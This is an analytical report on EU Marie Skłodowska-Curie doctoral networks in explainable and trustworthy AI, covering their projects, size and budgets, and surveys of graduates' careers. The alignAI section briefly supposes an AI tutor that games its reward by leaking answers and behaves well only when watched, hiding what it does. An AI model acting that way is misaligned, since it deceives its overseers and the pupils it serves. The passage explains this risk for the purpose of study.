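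### Robots that explain their actions

People often cannot tell whether a robot is listening to them or why it has just moved away. TRAIL divides this problem into what the University of Hamburg calls behaviour transparency and decision transparency. Behaviour transparency means showing what a robot is doing or about to do, through movement, facial expressions, sounds or speech. Decision transparency means finding out how the robot reached a decision, which is difficult when a neural network made it.

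*Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) summarises one of TRAIL's projects, based at a robotics institute in Barcelona. The project's first system, for a robot that tries to start interactions with passers-by in a public space, produces an explanation in three steps.

1. **Build a causal model.** The robot estimates the position of each person's body and uses features such as distance and gaze to judge how engaged that person is. It then decides whether to start an interaction. The causal model records which of these values affect which others. The program adds a branch for each person who arrives and removes it when they leave.
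2. **Search for a change that would reverse the decision.** Suppose the robot greets a woman who is standing nearby and looking at it. The program changes a value in the model and recalculates everything that depends on it. If she had stood a little further away, the robot might still have greeted her. If she had been looking elsewhere, her engagement score would have fallen and the robot would have waited. Her gaze is therefore a good explanation, because changing that one fact is enough.
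3. **Fill in a sentence template.** The robot could say that it greeted her because she was looking at it, and that it would otherwise have waited.

Unlike the surrogate models that NL4XAI studied, the causal model represents the robot's own decision procedure. It still has to match the software, and it explains only what happens after the robot has interpreted its camera images. If the robot wrongly detects that someone is looking away, its explanation can describe its decision accurately but be wrong about the person. Love and colleagues plan to have robots express uncertainty about their interpretations, for instance by saying that they believed a user was frustrated.

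They later extended the method to longer sequences of actions. Many robots use a behaviour tree, a branching plan that determines which action to try next and what to do if it fails. The program builds a causal model automatically from this tree and a model of the robot's surroundings, so the robot can explain a decision by referring to earlier ones. The explanations were accurate in a simulated cognitive exercise.

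Another system uses a language model to choose which of several explanation modules should answer a user's question. In tests with a home assistance robot, it chose correctly in 99.4% of cases, though this figure doesn't measure how often users understood the answer. The researchers also found that using a language model to put the finished explanation into words was more accurate than letting one handle the whole task.

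The team tested the original system with members of the public in 2024 to see whether explanations helped them understand the robot. In their 2026 summary, Love and colleagues report that the robot generated explanations automatically and in real time, which is an engineering result, but they give no figures for how well people understood it. Their review of the field suggests that firm conclusions are scarce because researchers measure understanding in many incompatible ways, rarely follow users over time, and seldom test outside controlled settings. The team's 2024 test was the only such evaluation the review found.

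CORDIS lists ten publications from TRAIL, mostly about interactions between people and robots. Only one, a survey of how neural networks represent concepts, is mainly about explaining their internal workings. The list is incomplete, and some papers can't be credited to a single doctoral network. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), for example, acknowledges funding from both TRAIL and another MSCA project, SWEET.

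Sources also disagree on TRAIL's size. CORDIS's *TRAnsparent InterpretabLe robots* counts ten recruited candidates, while IIIA-CSIC's *TRAIL (Horizon Europe)* says the network is training fifteen. The EU's count may leave out British posts, because the UK was outside Horizon Europe when TRAIL began and its government paid for British participants through a guarantee scheme. The University of Manchester lists its part of TRAIL under that scheme, and *Two Marie Sklodowska-Curie Early Stage Researcher in Robotics and AI* (Cangelosi, 2023) advertised two posts there. Adding those two would bring the total to twelve, which still leaves three unexplained.

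The figure of fifteen candidates probably comes from confusing the number of institutions with the number of people. Advertisements from Cangelosi and the University of Hamburg both describe a network of fifteen institutions, and PAL Robotics, the Spanish company that supplies TRAIL's humanoid robot, also counts fifteen partners. PAL Robotics puts the funding at 2 million euros, which fits ten candidates much better than fifteen. TUAI's budget is about 258,000 euros per candidate, and at that rate ten candidates would cost 2.6 million euros and fifteen would cost 3.9 million.

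### Aligning language models with human values

CORDIS lists education, positive mental health and news consumption as alignAI's three areas of application. Nine of the network's seventeen candidates work on these areas, with candidates from the social sciences and humanities "twinned" with technical ones. The other eight work on questions common to all three areas.

The network uses twinning because neither social scientists nor computer scientists can do the job alone. For a chatbot that supports mental health, a social scientist might find out when users want sympathy, practical advice or a referral to a professional. A computer scientist could then try to build a system that responds accordingly, and might find that some of those wishes can't be met together. The network plans to produce guidelines and test prototypes. It treats explainability as a way to help people oversee and audit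 language models, and fairness as a condition for everyone to benefit from them.

Seventeen also seems to be more than the grant rules allow. At 36 months each, the candidates would need 612 person-months, and the current maximum is 540. Separate national funding, as at Manchester, or shorter contracts could account for the extra posts.

In AI safety research, "alignment" usually means the narrower and in some ways harder task of making sure that an advanced AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, so a system can learn to get high scores in ways that nobody wanted. It might also learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. A capable system with the wrong goal could have reason to behave well in tests and hide what it is doing.

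A tutoring system shows the difference. Suppose it follows its instructions exactly but gives worse feedback to pupils who write in a second language, or does so much of the work that pupils learn little. That would be an alignment failure in alignAI's sense, and interviews with pupils and teachers could help reveal it. Now suppose developers reward the system for raising test scores, and it learns to leak the answers while appearing to teach whenever someone is watching. This would be an alignment problem in the safety sense, and a survey of human values would not help much because the developers already know they don't want cheating.

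The two problems overlap. Developers have to decide what they want from a system before they can check whether it is pursuing that, and better explanations might expose hidden goals as well as unfair decisions. But a system that reliably does what its developer wants can still serve values that its users reject, and knowing what users value offers little protection against a system that has learned to deceive them. alignAI's public description is about the impact of language models on people and society, and does not mention preventing advanced systems from pursuing unintended goals. Its name alone is therefore not enough reason to count its seventeen candidates among Europe's researchers on that problem.

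### Industry, a single university and health care

TUAI is closer to industrial machine learning than its full title suggests. The title refers to an "understanding" of AI through a transparent and explainable perspective, but the four research areas are time series, combining data from several sensors, federated learning, and the sustainability and trustworthiness of AI. The thirteen doctoral candidates are meant to test their solutions on commercial applications, and the associated partners include the car supplier Continental and the aerospace company GMV. The total budget is 3.36 million euros.

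HAIF covers a wider range of subjects but has only one host. CORDIS's *Human-centric artificial intelligence training and solutions* describes a programme for 25 candidates across Turku's faculties of technology, social sciences, law and humanities, with 17 associated partners. The University of Turku reports a total budget of 7.9 million euros, of which the COFUND grant covers 3.4 million (43%). The university's *8 doctoral researcher positions in MSCA COFUND project* was a second call to fill the eight places still empty, offering contracts of up to four years starting in January 2026.

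The two health networks disagree about what would make medical AI acceptable. TTRAIL treats the problem as largely technical. According to CORDIS, most radiotherapy patients still receive a standard dose, and current AI tools explain too little and often work poorly in new settings. TTRAIL's fifteen candidates will work on subjects such as predicting a patient's outcome, adjusting the dose during treatment and measuring uncertainty. Measuring uncertainty matters because a doctor may need to treat a confident prediction differently from a guess, even if the recommended dose is the same. *TTRAIL doctoral network accepted* (2026), a supervisor's announcement from March, says hiring for the uncertainty project would begin in the following months.

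JustHealth starts from the claim that trustworthy AI is not enough. In CORDIS's *For a socially just AI in healthcare*, the network argues that a system free of bias can still be deeply unjust, and that current ethics frameworks mostly neglect values from outside the West. For example, a screening tool might be equally accurate for every patient it examines but available only in cities. Critics could reply that the EU's definition of trustworthy AI already includes societal well-being, so JustHealth is objecting to a narrow reading of the term, though this reply answers the point about non-Western values less well.

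Its eight candidates will develop an alternative framework and apply it to two conditions. Freezing of gait, a sudden inability to step forward that is common in Parkinson's disease, mainly affects older people in Western countries. Rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart's valves, affects younger people in the Global South. The University of Macerata plans to run pilots on freezing of gait in Belgium and the Netherlands, and on rheumatic heart disease in South Africa. It was still advertising two of the eight posts in late 2025, with a deadline of 31 January 2026.

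## Where the candidates go, and what that says about Europe's AI workforce

Most candidates in the newer networks have not finished their doctorates, so they have no post-doctorate careers to track yet. The claim that these networks are building a European workforce for trustworthy AI therefore depends mostly on surveys of MSCA researchers in all fields and on the careers of a few candidates from the older networks.

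### How many people the networks train

The European Research Executive Agency says it has managed more than 1,200 AI-related projects since 2014, with over 1.7 billion euros of EU funding. About 75% are MSCA projects. The agency found them by searching titles, abstracts and keywords for more than fifty terms linked to AI, so the total includes projects that only use AI as a tool, for example to monitor wildlife or predict food hazards. It considers about half of the projects potentially very relevant to AI research.

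This count is a poor measure of how many people have trained in trustworthy AI. The average project received about 1.4 million euros, roughly a third of what a full-size doctoral network costs, probably because many MSCA grants pay for a single postdoctoral researcher.

NL4XAI, NoBIAS, LeADS, TRAIL, TUAI and alignAI have 81 doctoral posts between them, over about nine years. HAIF adds 25, and JustHealth and TTRAIL bring the total to 129. The list is incomplete because the EU has no separate category for such networks, but they are clearly a small part of the scheme. *Added value of MSCA doctorates* (Bera, Bitsakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Horizon Europe's doctoral networks had recruited more than 4,500 candidates across all fields by December 2025. TRAIL, TUAI and alignAI have 40 posts, which is less than 1% of that.

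### Do the networks improve careers?

Bera and colleagues wrote the most ambitious study of how doctoral networks affect careers. They all work for the European Research Executive Agency (REA), which manages the grants. The agency announced the results in *Prepared for career success* (June 2026), which says the "data leaves no room for doubt" about the programme's added value. Bera and colleagues are more careful in the study itself, where they ask readers to treat the employment results with caution.

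The main evidence is a survey from late 2024. The agency emailed about 58,400 people in the MSCA's records and asked them to pass the invitation on, especially to people outside the programme. It received 6,723 usable answers, about one for every nine emails, but the true response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people were forwarded the invitation. Of these answers, 2,925 came from current or former MSCA doctoral candidates, 607 from other doctoral researchers, and the rest from supervisors. Bera and colleagues emphasise that they heard from people in 85% of the networks funded between 2014 and 2024, but a network of fifteen candidates counts towards that figure even if only one person answered.

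Among doctoral graduates, 92% of MSCA fellows found a job within a year, 12 percentage points more than the comparison group. About a third of the fellows worked outside academia, 3.5 times the comparison group's rate.

The survey cannot separate the effect of the training from the selection of strong applicants. Networks recruit internationally and usually hire people willing to move to another country, who might find work quickly after any doctorate. If 92% of strong applicants got a job within a year wherever they trained, and 80% of average applicants did, a network that hired only strong applicants would show a 12-point gap even if its training made no difference. Bera and colleagues do not describe matching the two groups or adjusting for field or country. A better test would follow the runners-up for network posts who did doctorates elsewhere.

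The comparison group is another problem. Bera and colleagues acknowledge that people who heard about the survey through MSCA contacts may resemble MSCA participants, and argue that the real differences could be larger than the ones they found. That is possible for working conditions, but the survey probably exaggerates the difference in employment outside academia, because an invitation that academics forward to one another will mostly reach people who still work at universities. In the comparison group, 90% of graduates had stayed in academia, yet the study also cites an estimate that fewer than 20% of doctoral graduates do so. If that estimate were right, MSCA graduates would be unusually likely to stay in academia. The 3.5-fold difference is therefore weak evidence that the networks move people into industry.

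The figures for experience outside academia during the doctorate are also hard to reconcile. In the survey, 88% of MSCA candidates reported such experience, but the share falls to 65% when those on industrial doctorates are excluded. Even if every industrial candidate had such experience, they would have to make up about two thirds of respondents for both figures to be right. Industrial doctorates account for only 8.3% of the networks funded under Horizon Europe. The Commission's records put the share of candidates with experience outside academia at about 50% for networks funded under the previous programme. Survey respondents may have counted looser contact with companies, such as working on a joint paper.

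The finding that 94% of survey respondents saw added value in MSCA funding deserves little weight. About three quarters of respondents had taken part in the programme, and the invitation may have attracted people who support it. The agency advertised the survey as one about added value, as shown in the University of Warsaw's notice passing on the call, *Survey on the added value of MSCA PhDs*.

The study also leaves out graduation rates and the time candidates take to finish. The 92% therefore excludes people who gave up their doctorates, and estimating the size of a future workforce would require knowing how many did.

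In *Impact of the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA)*, Szybisty, Shawrav and Greco (2025) report a similar figure from an alumni survey, in which 93% of fellows found work within a year of finishing their fellowships. They wrote for the Marie Curie Alumni Association, which is asking the EU for at least 25 billion euros for the MSCA in its next research programme. Most MSCA researchers seem to find jobs fairly quickly, but these figures don't show that the networks are the reason.

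### Who stays in Europe

The European Commission asks every MSCA researcher to complete a questionnaire at the end of the fellowship and another two years later. The Commission's *End-of-fellowship surveys reveal career paths of MSCA alumni* (2025) gives results for people funded under Horizon 2020, the research programme that ran from 2014 to 2020. Two years after their fellowships ended, 69% of respondents were in the EU, 11% in the UK, 7% in other countries associated with the programme and 13% elsewhere.

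These figures don't suggest a large brain drain. According to Szybisty and colleagues, 40% of MSCA fellows come from outside the EU, so the programme may well bring in more researchers than it loses. The British share also doesn't consist only of people who left the EU, since British universities hosted many Horizon 2020 fellows. But the location figures combine doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from every field. AI researchers may be more likely to leave than most, because American technology companies offer them high salaries.

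The results also depend on who answered. By January 2021, almost half of the 28,000 people invited had completed the first questionnaire, according to EOC's *Survey finds high levels of satisfaction among MSCA fellows* (2021). By 2025 the Commission had more than 25,000 responses to the first questionnaire but only about 5,000 to the second. Many fellows had not yet reached the two-year point, so the second questionnaire's response rate can't be calculated from these figures. Still, people who have left research or moved to another continent are probably harder to reach and less inclined to reply.

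In the survey, 72% of fellows with jobs worked in academia immediately after the fellowship, and the share was similar two years later. Of those who had left academia, 43% worked for large companies and 26% for smaller ones. Only 8% of that group worked in public administration, which is about 2% of all employed fellows. If candidates in trustworthy AI followed the same pattern, about three people from the 129 posts counted above would go into public administration in all of Europe.

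Job security gives doctoral graduates a reason to choose companies. Two years after the fellowship, only 13% of former doctoral researchers in academia had permanent contracts. Among all former fellows, 82% of those in large companies and 80% of those in smaller ones had permanent contracts.

Former doctoral candidates are also more likely to be unemployed than former postdoctoral researchers. The rates were 9% and 2% in the 2025 results, and 7% and 1% in the previous edition, summarised in EOC's *MSCA end-of-fellowship surveys show high satisfaction with the programme*. In that earlier edition, 42% of fellows in information science and engineering, the category closest to AI, had gained experience outside academia, the highest share of any field. Two years later, 91% of those with jobs were still working in the subject of their fellowship.

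Doctoral candidates are less satisfied than postdoctoral researchers, according to Research Professional News' *Doctoral candidates have lower satisfaction rates than more experienced Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellows*, but they aren't necessarily unhappy. Biswas, Schiller and colleagues (2021) surveyed candidates in nine networks for *Doctoral Studies as part of an Innovative Training Network (ITN)*. More than 80% rated the experience favourably, and 98.3% would recommend it. They also said their experience depended largely on the host institution, country and supervisor, despite being in the same EU scheme.

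### Two careers after NL4XAI

In its report to the EU on CORDIS, NL4XAI called itself an "embryo" for a European explainable-AI industry and said the political importance of AI research assured its trainees of high employability. The later careers of Luca Nannini and Jaime Sevilla show two quite different ways such training can benefit candidates. Both are unusually visible among the sixteen people who held NL4XAI posts, so their careers are not evidence of what happened to the other fourteen or to the candidates of NoBIAS.

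Nannini's career better matches what the EU hoped for. He did his doctorate at Indra while enrolled at the University of Santiago de Compostela. According to Indra's *NL4XAI* (2023), its role was to train one researcher to develop a framework for explainability and ethics and apply it to process mining, which reconstructs how an organisation works from its digital records. Nannini was already interested in governance in 2022, when he argued in Mueller's *5 Q’s for Luca Nannini, Explainable AI researcher* that people do not always need to look inside an AI system if they have other grounds for trusting it, such as reports on data quality and monitoring after release.

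He now works at Piccadilly Labs in Spain and helps lead the drafting of prEN 18229, the European standard on AI trustworthiness. StandICT.eu's *Luca Nannini* lists him as project leader for the parts on transparency, accuracy and robustness, and as co-leader for human oversight. The standard is meant to turn the AI Act's requirements into specific steps a company can follow and an inspector can check. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a company that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

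This gives Nannini's work unusual reach for someone who finished a doctorate in 2024. The standard could affect what every maker of a high-risk system tells its customers, while a thesis on explanation methods might influence a few dozen researchers. The EU also badly needs this work, since missing standards helped to delay the rules on high-risk systems. The standard is still a draft, so the benefits Nannini lists on the StandICT.eu page, such as lower costs for small companies, are predictions.

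The network gave Nannini relevant training and contacts, and he has kept at least one of those contacts. In 2026 he and Alonso-Moral, NL4XAI's deputy coordinator, presented a conference tutorial on explainability under the AI Act. According to IEEE WCCI's *Operationalizing AI Explainability for EU AI Act Compliance*, Nannini also leads training in AI compliance for European market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with the law.

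Sevilla joined NL4XAI's Aberdeen project in 2020 and paused his doctorate in 2022. That year he co-founded Epoch, now called Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI such as growth in the computing power used to train models. His CV lists grants to Epoch of $1.9 million in 2022 and $6.9 million in 2023 from the American funder Open Philanthropy. The second grant is larger than the budget of a typical doctoral network.

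NL4XAI's records list Sevilla among the candidates who resigned. But he stayed in AI research and went on to run an institute, Epoch AI, and another candidate built on his work. A funder that counts only completed doctorates would miss this. However, Epoch AI's main subject isn't explainability, and the network may have had little to do with its creation. Sevilla had been affiliated with a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk since 2019, before his doctorate began. It would be a stretch to credit the MSCA with Epoch AI, or to count Sevilla as a specialist in explainable AI whom Europe gained.

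### What Europe needs these people for

The AI Act creates work for such specialists, some of it in government. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires each member state to give its national authorities enough permanent staff with in-depth knowledge of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technical specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators.

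The networks are small even compared with these needs. If each of the 27 member states wanted five people with doctorates in trustworthy AI, they would need 135 in total, more than all the posts in the networks described here. Most of the networks' candidates will probably stay in universities or join companies. Governments can teach some of these skills to people they already employ, as with Nannini's training for market surveillance authorities. This is faster than waiting for a doctoral network to win funding, recruit and finish.

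Graduates who work for companies can still be part of the trustworthy AI workforce, because companies have to carry out most of the Act's requirements themselves. An engineer who keeps a discriminatory hiring tool off the market may do more good than an inspector who finds it later. But the Commission's survey would not distinguish that engineer from a former candidate who improves an online shop's recommendations. Showing that the networks supply the right workforce would require data on what their graduates do, as well as on who employs them.

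The skills taught in these networks also match some regulatory needs better than others. LeADS and NoBIAS trained people in questions that national authorities will face, such as when an organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias. The AI Office needs people who can test the largest language models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, but none of the networks, including alignAI, focused mainly on this.

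### Three years of pay for a longer doctorate

A common criticism of the networks is that they pay candidates for 36 months when many doctorates take four years. In the REA's survey, 78% of MSCA candidates said the length of their funding made it difficult to finish, 28 percentage points more than in the comparison group. The sample's flaws apply here too, but this result is easier to believe because it reflects badly on a programme the agency runs. Most candidates in the survey by Biswas and colleagues also seemed to find it hard to complete a doctorate in three years while meeting the demands of both the network and the host.

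Those demands are part of the problem, because network schools and secondments take time away from the thesis. One candidate told Bera and colleagues that six months at a partner institution had left no time to visit universities that were stronger in the candidate's own subject.

Hosts can extend a candidate's contract beyond three years with their own money, and many presumably do. But candidates can't rely on an extension when they accept a post, and those at poorer universities are less likely to get one. Bera and colleagues found that the three-year limit often makes candidates look for other funding in their final year. In the 2024 edition of the Commission's survey, which would count a candidate on an extended contract as employed, 15% of doctoral fellows were unemployed when their fellowships ended. Some of them were probably still writing their theses.

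Bera and colleagues recommend paying candidates for four years and extending networks from four years to five. At the 2026 rates, each candidate's fourth year would cost 93,120 euros before country and family adjustments. Without a larger budget, the scheme could train about 1,460 people, a quarter fewer than the 1,950 the Commission forecast for the 2026 call. If 60% of candidates now finish, 80% would have to finish under the longer contracts to produce as many doctorates for the same money.

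An increase that large seems unlikely if most candidates eventually finish. They may in NL4XAI, where ten of the eleven projects could still lead to a doctorate. The better argument for a fourth year is that candidates would finish sooner and with less financial worry. A fourth year might also help the networks recruit. Bera and colleagues report that relatively few EU citizens take part, and suggest that MSCA pay is becoming less competitive with national doctoral salaries. Someone choosing between a three-year network contract and a four-year national one at similar pay has good reason to take the national one, especially in AI, where a company may offer more than either.
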